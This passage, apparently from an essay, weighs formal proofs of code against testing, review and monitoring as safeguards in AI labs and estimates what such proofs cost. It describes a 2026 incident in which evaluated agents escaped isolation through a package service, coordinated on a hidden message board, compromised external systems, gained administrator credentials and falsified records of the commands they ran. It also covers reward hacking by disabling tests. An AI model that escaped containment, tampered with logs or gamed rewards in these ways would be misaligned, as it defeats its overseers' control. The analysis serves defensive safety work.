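For 100,000 lines, this gives 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI makes the work ten times faster. The essay assumes that no one would put in more than 7,500 person-years, an estimate of the effort behind the Linux kernel as of 2008. With a tenfold speed-up, about 500,000 lines would be possible within that limit. As a lower-risk option, the essay recommends choosing widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines. Candidates include Firecracker (50,000 lines) and KVM (150,000), which both run virtual machines.

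These figures are rough because they rest on one project and leave out the work of writing specifications. The essay's evidence about AI's speed also stops at 2025, so its most plausible estimate, a speedup of 3 to 10 times over the next few years, may be too low. But if effort grows with the square of program size, small boundary programs have an advantage however fast AI becomes. Ten separate programs of 10,000 lines would take a tenth of the effort of one program of 100,000 lines, if the connections between them are simple.

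### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of evaluations that were supposed to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. They used this service as a message board and as a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

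Two researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

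The agents also gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Proofs could have prevented some of these failures. Agents took control of a machine that hosted them by using a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. An isolation layer with a proof of integrity would have blocked this if the proof's assumptions held. A different flaw let agents with ordinary credentials become administrators of the package service. Nobody could have proved that the service's code gave administrator powers only to authorized users, so a proof requirement would have kept the code from being deployed.

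The route to the internet is a harder case. Even if OpenAI had correctly proved that each test machine could send data only to the package service, the agents would still have got out, because the service made internet requests on their behalf. The specification also had to rule out every indirect route. A proof of that would have had to cover the package service, a third-party product with many functions, and would have failed because the route existed, though the attempt might have led someone to notice the problem. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment. High-risk work may now use only a cached internet-access service, and only for specific workflows. That service would be a more realistic candidate for proof because its job is so limited.

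The agents needed no software flaw to set up the first message board, in May. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the package service, which they used to leave each other notes. Wijk and colleagues add that the permissions needed to install packages were enough to post on the main board in July, and that, as they understand it, the service's makers didn't explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate. Even a service proved to work as its makers intended would therefore have allowed the message board. Proving confidentiality between agents would have ruled the board out, but no ordinary shared cache could meet that specification, because one agent's download changes what another can see. OpenAI would have had to give each agent a separate copy of the cache or carefully hide each agent's activity from the others.

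Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents made a command appear different from the one that ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different logs. Either way, a proof that the log matches the commands that ran would directly address this problem, if the agents couldn't access the program that keeps the log.

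The agents' administrator access shows how much the wording of a rule matters. By 19 July, agents could produce administrator credentials that the package service accepted, and they then obtained further credentials from the cluster. If they had tried to change an evaluation's settings, a permission system proven to enforce "only administrators can change settings" might have allowed it. A stronger rule would be that nothing in the research environment can change the settings of a running evaluation, whatever credentials it presents.

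No proof about code could have addressed the other causes. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and then given it tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July evidence supports this view, because proofs could have closed several routes but the agents would still have had the same reasons to look for others.

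### Hardware, configuration and credentials

Every proof of isolation assumes that the hardware works as its model describes, and a processor flaw can break that assumption even if every step of the proof is correct. The developers of seL4 reply that stating the assumptions exactly reduces what people have to check from many thousands of lines to a few small, specific pieces. That helps, but capable agents can search the same pieces for flaws. Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve. This is true of the theorem, but a better model may also be better at finding where the real machine differs from the theorem's description of it. So OpenAI's advice to use several independent controls, and never to assume that any one of them is fully robust, applies to proved controls as well.

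Misconfiguration is a more ordinary danger, since a proved kernel gives little protection if someone grants two experiments write access to the same files. In some configurations of seL4, developers describe in a formal language who may access what, and a verified program sets up the system to match that description when it starts. This is only a partial remedy, because someone still has to write a good description and keep it up to date. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so a proof requirement would have to cover changes to the configuration as well as to the code.

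Letting an AI write the description can also produce safety conditions that are true only because they restrict nothing. Moon and Varshney used language models to produce the specifications and proofs for their framework. In one trial, their template for safety conditions had no field for the program's main action. A model that could see the program's code left the nearest field empty, so the condition on that field had nothing to restrict. The result passed all three of their quality checks and the final proof. They recommend an extra check that each safety condition applies to something the program can do.

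The hardest objection to answer is that a correct permission system grants access to anyone with the right credentials, including a careless employee or an agent with a stolen key. The best reply is to make sure that no credential grants dangerous powers. Saidi reports that even Amazon's most privileged operators can use only audited interfaces with no access to customers' workloads. A laboratory could protect its stored weights and evaluations in progress the same way. It can't remove every dangerous power, because some people must be able to design evaluations and approve new models. If an agent persuades them with a misleading report, the adoption gate will let the agent's model through and still meet its specification.

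## The case that proofs about code miss the main danger

Sceptics think the whole pipeline has the same weakness as the adoption gate. They argue that correct training code can still produce a successor with harmful aims. If they are right, proofs about code address the smaller danger and use up effort that could go towards the larger one.

### A faultless program with the wrong reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and comes to favour the actions that earn more. A very simple program of this kind might look like this:

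```
def learn(actions, reward, tries):
    total = {a: 0 for a in actions}
    for a in actions:
        for _ in range(tries):
            total[a] += reward(a)
    return max(actions, key=total.get)
```

The program tries every action the same number of times and returns one with the highest total reward. This description is also its specification, and a proof that the program meets it would be short.

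Suppose an agent has to repair faulty software. `reward` runs the software's tests and returns 1 if no test fails and 0 otherwise. The agent can make an honest repair, which succeeds six times in ten, or switch off any test that fails, which earns the reward every time. After 1,000 tries of each, the honest repair totals about 600 and switching off tests totals 1,000. The program therefore returns "switch off tests", as its specification requires. A bug might even have helped, because a version that skipped the last action on the list could have returned the honest repair.

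A proof that the agent can't write to the test files would remove this option. But the agent could then write software that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, much as Anthropic's C compiler contained hard-coded values that satisfied its tests. This would break no rule about files and still earn the full reward. If the software had a complete specification, a machine-checked proof could replace the tests as the source of reward. However, nobody can write such a specification for most of what people want from an AI system.

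A better reward would still not determine what a trained network aims at, because the reward depends only on how the network behaves in training. Two networks that behave identically in training earn the same reward, even if one of them would behave very differently once it had more power. A proof that the training code is correct doesn't show which of the two it has produced.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

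Some advocates of proof want to verify what an AI system does in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's output, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. Andrew Dickson criticised both this approach and Tegmark and Omohundro's in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson point by point.

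Dickson's central objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proof covered only the program, so it didn't guarantee a successful landing or rule out a defective transistor. The essay replies that an inexact model can support a guarantee if all its errors are on the cautious side. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true without being precise. This also answers Dickson's worry that nobody could measure the starting state of the world in enough detail, because a bound needs less data than an exact prediction.

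Someone still has to show that the model is cautious. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that a world model only moves the problem, since people then need a reason to believe the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overclaim, and would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

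Dickson also argues that advocates promise certainty where engineers can offer only estimates, and that any guarantee would cover only a short time. According to the essay, a proof can establish a bound, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating, and short guarantees can be enough. An advanced controller could run a system for as long as a proof shows that a simpler backup could still return it to safety. This is a good answer for a power grid but a weaker one for AI research, where an adversary may search for the remaining 1% and no backup can recover weights that have leaked.

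The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows most clearly how much depends on which property is proved. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove such a machine makes nothing harmful, because predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole body. The essay suggests checking only whether the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. That check would block some useful gene therapies and miss a sequence that codes for a toxin. Other defenders reply, more convincingly, that the machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a biosafety authority. People would then judge the biology, and the proof would cover only the signature check.

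Many of the proposals concern narrow properties of machines, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a chip stops working outside a permitted area. Objections about modelling viruses or societies hardly affect these proposals or a rule that no experiment may alter its grading files.

Two of Dickson's objections still apply to narrow properties. The first is that people can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. The essay proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. For software, a laboratory can compare the file it runs with the file the proof covers, though it still has to trust the hardware. Dickson also argues that AI will help too late, because it will master finding proofs before it masters writing models and specifications. The essay cites a rise from 26% to 63% in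 one year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, but this is evidence about finding proofs, where Dickson already expected progress.

The narrow reply, however, gives up any claim about the model's aims. The essay accepts this limit, describing the goal as containing a powerful system while still getting useful answers from it, and says the approach is unsuitable for chatbots. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. The essay's closest answer is to accept only solutions proven to be correct and unique. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of hidden information. But AI-written code rarely qualifies, since many different programs can meet the same specification.

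### Running a network before anyone can prove anything about it

Tegmark proposes deploying verified code written by networks instead of the networks themselves. But the networks have to be trained first, and training a network means running it. In reinforcement learning, a network may take many actions, often with real tools, before its weights reach their final values, so any proof about the finished network comes after an unfinished one has already acted. Taken literally, Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that powerful computers run only proved programs would forbid training new networks on those computers.

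The best way around this is to prove that the training environment lets nothing out except through a checker, whatever the network computes. This is the selective approach again, and the July 2026 incident shows how hard it is when agents need outside software to do their work. It also makes research awkward, because if a network fails its safety proof, people will want to run it to find out why, and they will then be reading output from a system that may be able to manipulate them.

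*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a related gap, in which a new version of a system acts unchecked because it starts work before its verification finishes. A laboratory can close this gap at deployment by waiting for verification to finish, but it can't do that during training because the network has to act to learn.

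A trained network is also hard to verify. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully, and doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Laboratories would therefore have a strong incentive to keep deploying networks, with or without proofs.

### What the impossibility results exclude

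A more sweeping objection is that verifying AI systems is mathematically impossible. It usually rests on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever alter the grading files. For any program $M$ and input $w$, one could write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$ in a sealed simulation and then alters the grading files. The new program alters them exactly when $M$ finishes on $w$, so the checker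 could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, just as a short argument proved the function `largest` correct. The theorem also depends on programs being allowed to run without limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that an automatic gate can be exactly right about a score with a time limit if it also has a limited number of candidates to test.

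They prove that without such limits, no automatic gate can accept every real improvement to an AI system and nothing else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so either decision is a mistake. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't remove the problem, and hiding the gate only makes the bad case harder to find.

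Gumbau Mezquita's main result concerns systems that modify themselves. Let $P$ be the set of behaviours that count as safe, and let $\Phi$ be the procedure that turns a program $x$ into its next version, $\Phi(x)$. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every $x$ whether

$$x \in P \iff \Phi(x) \in P,$$

where $x \in P$ means that the behaviour of $x$ is safe. In words, no algorithm can always tell whether the two versions have the same safety status. The conditions are that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, that a program which never produces any output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that at least one safe program becomes unsafe. Having the same status before and after is then itself a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies. Most safety rules would count a program that does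 nothing as safe, but the argument also works that way round if such a program stays safe.

Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it produces an output for every input, and the modification removes every output except the one for input 0. The modification makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is correct whenever the current version is safe. The hard part is finding out whether the current version is safe. The stronger conclusion does hold for some kinds of modification, such as one that makes the next version safe only if the current program finishes on some other input.

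The paper also claims that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee, but says the theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself. A pipeline could, for example, allow any change that leaves a proved output filter in place. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle limit recursive improvement without ruling it out.

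### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

Rice's theorem doesn't make a proof requirement impossible, because the rule rejects any program that lacks a proof and so doesn't need a procedure that can decide the safety of every program. But it also rejects safe and useful code that nobody has proved safe.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate requiring a proof of improvement never accepts a false improvement but misses infinitely many real ones. Proving that an update is better may require proving that the current program would never produce the right answer, however long it ran, and no fixed, sound proof system can prove every true statement of that kind. We can infer little from this about how often the gate would miss improvements in practice, though, since the missed cases may be programs that nobody would write. Programmers who believe their code is correct usually have a reason, and that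 reason can often be turned into a proof.

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) tested a gate for changes to 147,456 adjustable weights added to GPT-2, a small language model. The gate accepted only changes within a set distance of the starting weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of its error at predicting text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside that distance were safe, but the gate would have refused all 100 tested outside it, 92 of which were also safe. The guarantee that accepted changes would be safe was conditional, because Scrivens estimated the safe distance from measurements and did not prove it.

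For code, the burden of requiring a proof depends mostly on what the proof has to show. A script that averages scores has no reason to write to the grading files, and running it without write access makes it almost trivial to prove that it won't. But requiring proof that a new form of attention improves a model would block every such idea. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the same critic asks how much economically valuable work would remain if AI could do only tasks with provable answers. The essay names suitable fields, including electrical grids and supply chains, but gives no estimate. The reply therefore works well for narrow safety properties and badly for a rule that demands proof of everything people want from the code.

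### What testing, review, monitoring and staged adoption can catch

A laboratory could instead put the same effort into other safeguards, such as testing. In the case of the agent that learned to switch off tests, a separate set that it couldn't reach would show that the software was still faulty. People can also test the trained model itself by putting it in a difficult situation and seeing what it does, without first defining good behaviour in a formal language. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that searches for inputs that violate a stated property. About a million developers use it, which suggests that people will adopt a partial check if it is easy enough.

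Tests can mislead even when nobody is cheating. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of updates that raises a system's test score while the system gets worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen to five, but the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

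Small error rates also add up over many updates. Scrivens considers a million proposed changes in which the chances of accepting a harmful one may total no more than 1. In that model, a gate based on tests can accept at most about 87 in every million safe changes, while a gate based on proofs accepts about 500,000. The figures assume a particular overlap between safe and harmful changes, and the theory covers continuous changes to weights, not edits to code. The advantage also disappears wherever nobody can define "safe" mathematically, as with a model's aims.

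Human reviewers can notice that the specification is wrong. Someone who read the reward function before training might see that it gives the agent a reason to switch off tests, and someone who read the agent's changes would probably see that the agent had done so. Moser and colleagues point out that the theorem about automatic gates doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, but human reviewers can still miss problems. They already struggle to keep up with AI-written code, and a capable agent may write a persuasive explanation for a bad change.

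Monitoring can catch harmful behaviour that nobody thought to specify, because it tracks what a system does. A monitor could raise an alert when the agent edited a test file. By then the agent has already acted, and the alert helps only if someone stops the agent, which OpenAI's staff did not do before the July attack. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic who supports monitoring goes too far in arguing that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. Every guarantee rests on assumptions about the hardware and the environment, and a monitor can detect when some of them fail.

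With staged adoption, a laboratory gives a new model a few low-stakes jobs and widens its access only if it does them well. Users would find that the agent's "repaired" software still failed before many people depended on it. But a model that behaved well until it had enough access to do serious harm would pass every stage. It could also pass the tests and human review, and give a monitor nothing to report. A proof of isolation wouldn't reveal the model's aims either, but it would limit what the model could reach when it stopped behaving well.

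## What proofs of AI-written code cost

Until recently, proving code correct took a great deal of effort, which sceptics would rather put into testing and monitoring. The team that proved the seL4 kernel correct in 2009 wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, which took around 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and each person verified about two lines of code per working day. If a person-year costs $200,000, each line of code cost about $460 to verify.

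The other landmark is CompCert, a C compiler from 2005. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert was one of the first big successes in verifying software, because it showed that people could prove a realistic, optimising compiler correct. Both teams chose software that many other programs depend on, which helped justify the work.

In July 2025, engineers at the blockchain developer Category proved by hand that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. Even this modest proof took four person-weeks, according to Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. The company would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of the proof automatically.

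### Test results from 2025 and 2026

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications and used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The success rates that Tegmark quotes for Dafny (82%) and Lean (27%) come from this test. The rate for Verus was 44%.

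The order is not surprising, because in Lean the model has to write more of the proof itself. But the percentages aren't directly comparable across languages, because about 4,000 of the 6,400 Lean tasks come from a collection that has no Dafny or Verus version.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) is a harder test, built from 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. The best of ten models, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from an English description 97.51% of the time and an acceptable specification 57.16% of the time. Given a correct specification and program, it wrote a proof that Verus accepted 13.82% of the time. When it had to produce all three for the same problem, it succeeded on 6.76%. Multiplying the three separate rates gives about 7.7%, so the low end-to-end rate is mostly due to the proof step.

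Five months later, that step was hardly an obstacle. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications for 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, the most expensive cost $5.67, and the whole run cost $1,792 at list prices.

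These results look contradictory until one compares what the models had to do.

| Test | The model received | The model wrote | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Specification | Code and proof | 5 for most tasks | 82% Dafny, 44% Verus, 27% Lean |
| Xie and colleagues, proof only | Specification and code | Verus proof | 1 | 13.82% |
| Xie and colleagues, end to end | English description | Specification, code and proof | 1 | 6.76% |
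| Serbanuta and colleagues | Specification, code and English description | Lean proof | Up to 40 official checks in 3 hours | 100% |

A model could change its program to make the proof easier in the 2025 test, but not in VeriContest's proof task, where it also had only one attempt. The agents in October could run Lean as often as they liked on scratch copies before submitting.

Using a newer model helps at least as much as making extra attempts. With the same tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the sample theorems it tried, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten on most settings, for about 50 cents per theorem. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 under VeriContest's original Verus rules on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on one.

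Experts had already settled the specifications and the code for the October result, so it doesn't replace the end-to-end figure. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report in *Verified but Vacuous* that a pipeline of seven cooperating agents completed the whole task 7.79% of the time on VeriContest's LeetCode problems, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.5 on the same problems. They caution that the two had different budgets for attempts and repairs. The pipeline used Opus 4.7, an older model than the one that later proved every theorem.

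VeriContest problems are also easier to verify than research code. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need floating-point arithmetic or complicated data structures, because Verus doesn't support them. They also discarded problems that an agent and then a human expert couldn't verify within a short time limit. The price of $1.20 per proof is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to verify the floating-point code that trains neural networks.

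### 180 million lines of proof

Contest problems are short and self-contained. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tried verifying existing, widely used software, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the results. The project covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes.

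A fuzz test needs an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Claude turned 239 of these entry points into specifications. For a compiled program $P$, the property was roughly

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } P \text{ run on } x \text{ exits normally.}$$

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). Fuzzing can't rule these out even for very small inputs, because there are $2^{64}$ possible eight-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a million every second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all.

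Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they came to about 180 million lines. The proofs for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took up around 600,000 lines. One function in a parser for JSON, a common data format, had 391 lines of source code and needed some 630,000 lines of proof. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, 70 times the ratio for seL4, even though the seL4 team proved much more than the absence of crashes.

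The main reason is probably that these proofs are about the compiled program, so they have to follow individual machine instructions, including those of the standard C library that the compiler builds into the program. In return, nobody has to trust the compiler. The length also matters less than it would have in 2009, because no person writes or reads the proofs, and the whole project took a few weeks.

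Writing this much proof is no longer unusual. In 2005, a Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem was a landmark at about 60,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

OpenNET reports that trying to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs. This benefit offsets some of the expense of proofs, because a laboratory that paid for them would find bugs that it would otherwise have to look for separately.

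In two smaller parts of the project, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved in Verus that it matched a formal description of Python's behaviour. To check that description, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

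The guarantees assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in. They also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, an open design that few servers use, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. The proofs cover only the chosen entry points in the libraries, and a decoder that never crashes may still return the wrong picture. Claude also failed on some targets, for which Anthropic is publishing only the specifications.

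Proofs about code may take more work on a more realistic machine. In mid-September 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began working on proofs for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and many servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an x86 program that uses glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. Before reaching its own code, even a very simple program of this kind executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as its RISC-V equivalent.

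Leip's example is a standard function that compares two pieces of text. The simple version in the RISC-V work has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. On Zellic's processor, glibc uses a version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is faster. Optimised code is harder to prove correct, and AI laboratories optimise their code heavily.

Zellic's proof covers every run of the program from start to finish, but it assumes a particular processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during start-up. Like the RISC-V work, it covers only single-threaded programs. The start-up code and the processor model only have to be built once, since later proofs can reuse them.

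### Specifications, checking and repair

The prices so far are mostly for finding proofs. A proof requirement has three other costs, which have not fallen at the same rate.

Somebody has to write each specification and check that it is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this is now the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think the bugs are real and the method is very good for finding them. But the run doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because the model chose what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification and stands to benefit from their conclusion, but VeriContest supports that conclusion.

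At least two experts reviewed every VeriContest problem, but Xie and colleagues still found 60 incomplete specifications when they turned the specifications into programs and ran them on deliberately wrong answers. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. Research code often has no English description at all, while contest problems come with unusually clear ones.

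AI can reduce the work of writing specifications when it can base them on existing code or tests. The Anthropic project started from fuzz tests that programmers had written for another purpose. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that translates code between proof assistants and derives each specification from the original program, so nobody writes one by hand. Theorem Labs expects this to help with large codebases, where much new work rearranges existing features without changing what they do. It helps less with an experiment whose purpose is to do something new.

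People still have to review the parts that a proof checker accepts without proof. Based on one verification project, Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* recommends writing those parts by hand and using the model only for proofs. Succinct never caught Claude cheating. It found most of the problems only after building a custom tool that made the material easier to review.

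Checking is the cheapest of the four. It uses ordinary processors and no language model, and a laboratory can repeat it at any time. Serbanuta and colleagues rechecked every proof in their main run from a clean copy. With very long proofs, delay is more likely to be a problem than expense. At an assumed ten lines a second, a single processor would need 17.5 hours to check the proof for the JSON parser. Splitting the proof into independent lemmas and checking them in parallel would shorten this.

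Repair is the work of keeping a proof valid when the code changes. If an agent renames a variable in the function `largest` from earlier, the old proof needs almost no repair. If the agent changes the function to return the position of the largest number, the specification, the loop invariant and the proof all have to change. Proofs about compiled programs break more easily, because a new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same source code.

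An agent can replace the old proof of a short function for about a dollar, so repair is a minor expense. Repair is still expensive when the proof is very long or when a person has to approve a new specification.

Experiment code is a bad case for required proofs because each version may run only a few times. Suppose an agent revises a script 20 times and runs each version once. If unproved code is not allowed to run, each version needs its own proof, and many need a new specification because the agent is changing what the script does. Each proof then covers a single run. By contrast, even a $100,000 proof about the isolation program would cost $10 per run over 10,000 runs.

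### An estimate for one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory merges one million lines of AI-written code a week and requires a proof for all of it. This number is an assumption, chosen because it is easy to scale. The weekly cost of finding proofs is

$$\text{cost} = L \times r \times c,$$

where $L$ is the number of lines of code, $r$ is the number of lines of proof per line of code, and $c$ is the price of a line of proof.

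Serbanuta and colleagues give an average cost of $1.35 per theorem, including the model's failed drafts. The one proof whose length they mention added about 150 lines. If that length is typical, $c$ is about 0.9 cents per line. There are three candidates for $r$. The first assumes that the average contest solution is 25 lines long.

| Basis for the ratio | Lines of proof per line of code | Cost per line of code | Cost per week |
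|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems in Lean | 8 | $0.07 | $71,000 |
| seL4 | 23 | $0.21 | $207,000 |
| Compiled JSON parser | 1,600 | $14.50 | $14.5 million |

The lowest figure is about $3.7 million a year, which a frontier laboratory would hardly notice. The highest is about $750 million a year.

Checking the proofs adds very little to the cost. At one minute of processor time per theorem and 5 cents per processor-hour, the contest-style proofs would cost about $44 a week to check. At ten lines a second, the 1.6 billion lines in the last row would cost about $2,200. Both speeds are guesses, but checking would still add little to the cost if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

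The computing bill depends mostly on the ratio $r$, which varies 200-fold between the rows. In turn, $r$ depends mainly on whether the proofs concern source code or compiled programs, and on how complicated the code is. The choice of model matters much less. Serbanuta and colleagues proved the whole benchmark again, giving every theorem first to a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, and passing only its failures to Opus 5.5. The recorded cost fell by 64%, to $0.48 per proof, but the true cost is somewhat higher because some sessions weren't recorded.

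The price $c$ is the least reliable input. At 0.9 cents a line, seL4's 200,000 lines of proof would cost $1,800, which is hard to believe. Long proofs about interconnected code surely take more searching per line than short proofs about contest problems, so the middle row is probably too low. The last row could be too high, because proofs about machine instructions are repetitive and some of the JSON parser's proof presumably covers library code that other programs share. Prices are also falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. A laboratory that runs its own models also pays for computing rather than list prices.

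None of these figures includes the cost of people's time. At 25 lines per function, a million lines contain 40,000 functions. Spending five minutes reading each function's specification would take about 3,300 hours a week, or 83 people working full time. At $100 an hour, that would cost $333,000 a week, almost five times the lowest figure for the proofs. A laboratory could let AI systems approve the specifications instead, but then people would no longer know what the proofs had established.

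One way to avoid most of that reading is to require the same property of every program, such as never writing to the grading files. People would have to review one specification carefully instead of 40,000. The other is to require proofs only for the programs that handle isolation, access and evaluation. If those programs change by 1,000 lines a week, the proofs would cost about $14,500 a week even at the JSON parser's ratio, and one person could read the 40 specifications in an afternoon.

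## Proving GPU kernels and compilers correct

GPU kernels are the most favourable part of the pipeline for proof because, unlike most research code, they usually come with a specification. A programmer describes an operation in a few lines of PyTorch, a common neural network library, and an AI agent writes a much faster version for a particular GPU. As in de Moura's shortcut, the slow, readable version serves as the specification, and the proof has to show that the fast version is equivalent to it.

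Tests miss some of the worst bugs in kernels. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, each working on its own part of the data. The threads form blocks, and those in the same block share a small, fast memory. A data race occurs when one thread writes to a memory cell while another reads or writes the same cell, and nothing fixes their order. The result may then depend on which thread gets there first. Programmers prevent races within a block with barriers, which no thread may pass until the others have arrived.

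*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) gives an example of a race that tests missed. GPT-4.1 wrote a kernel for the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each thread handled four numbers, but threads in several blocks all wrote the numbers left over at the end. Nothing is left over when the input's length is a multiple of four, and the kernel passed repeated tests. NVIDIA's race detector didn't find the bug either.

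### Comparing formulas

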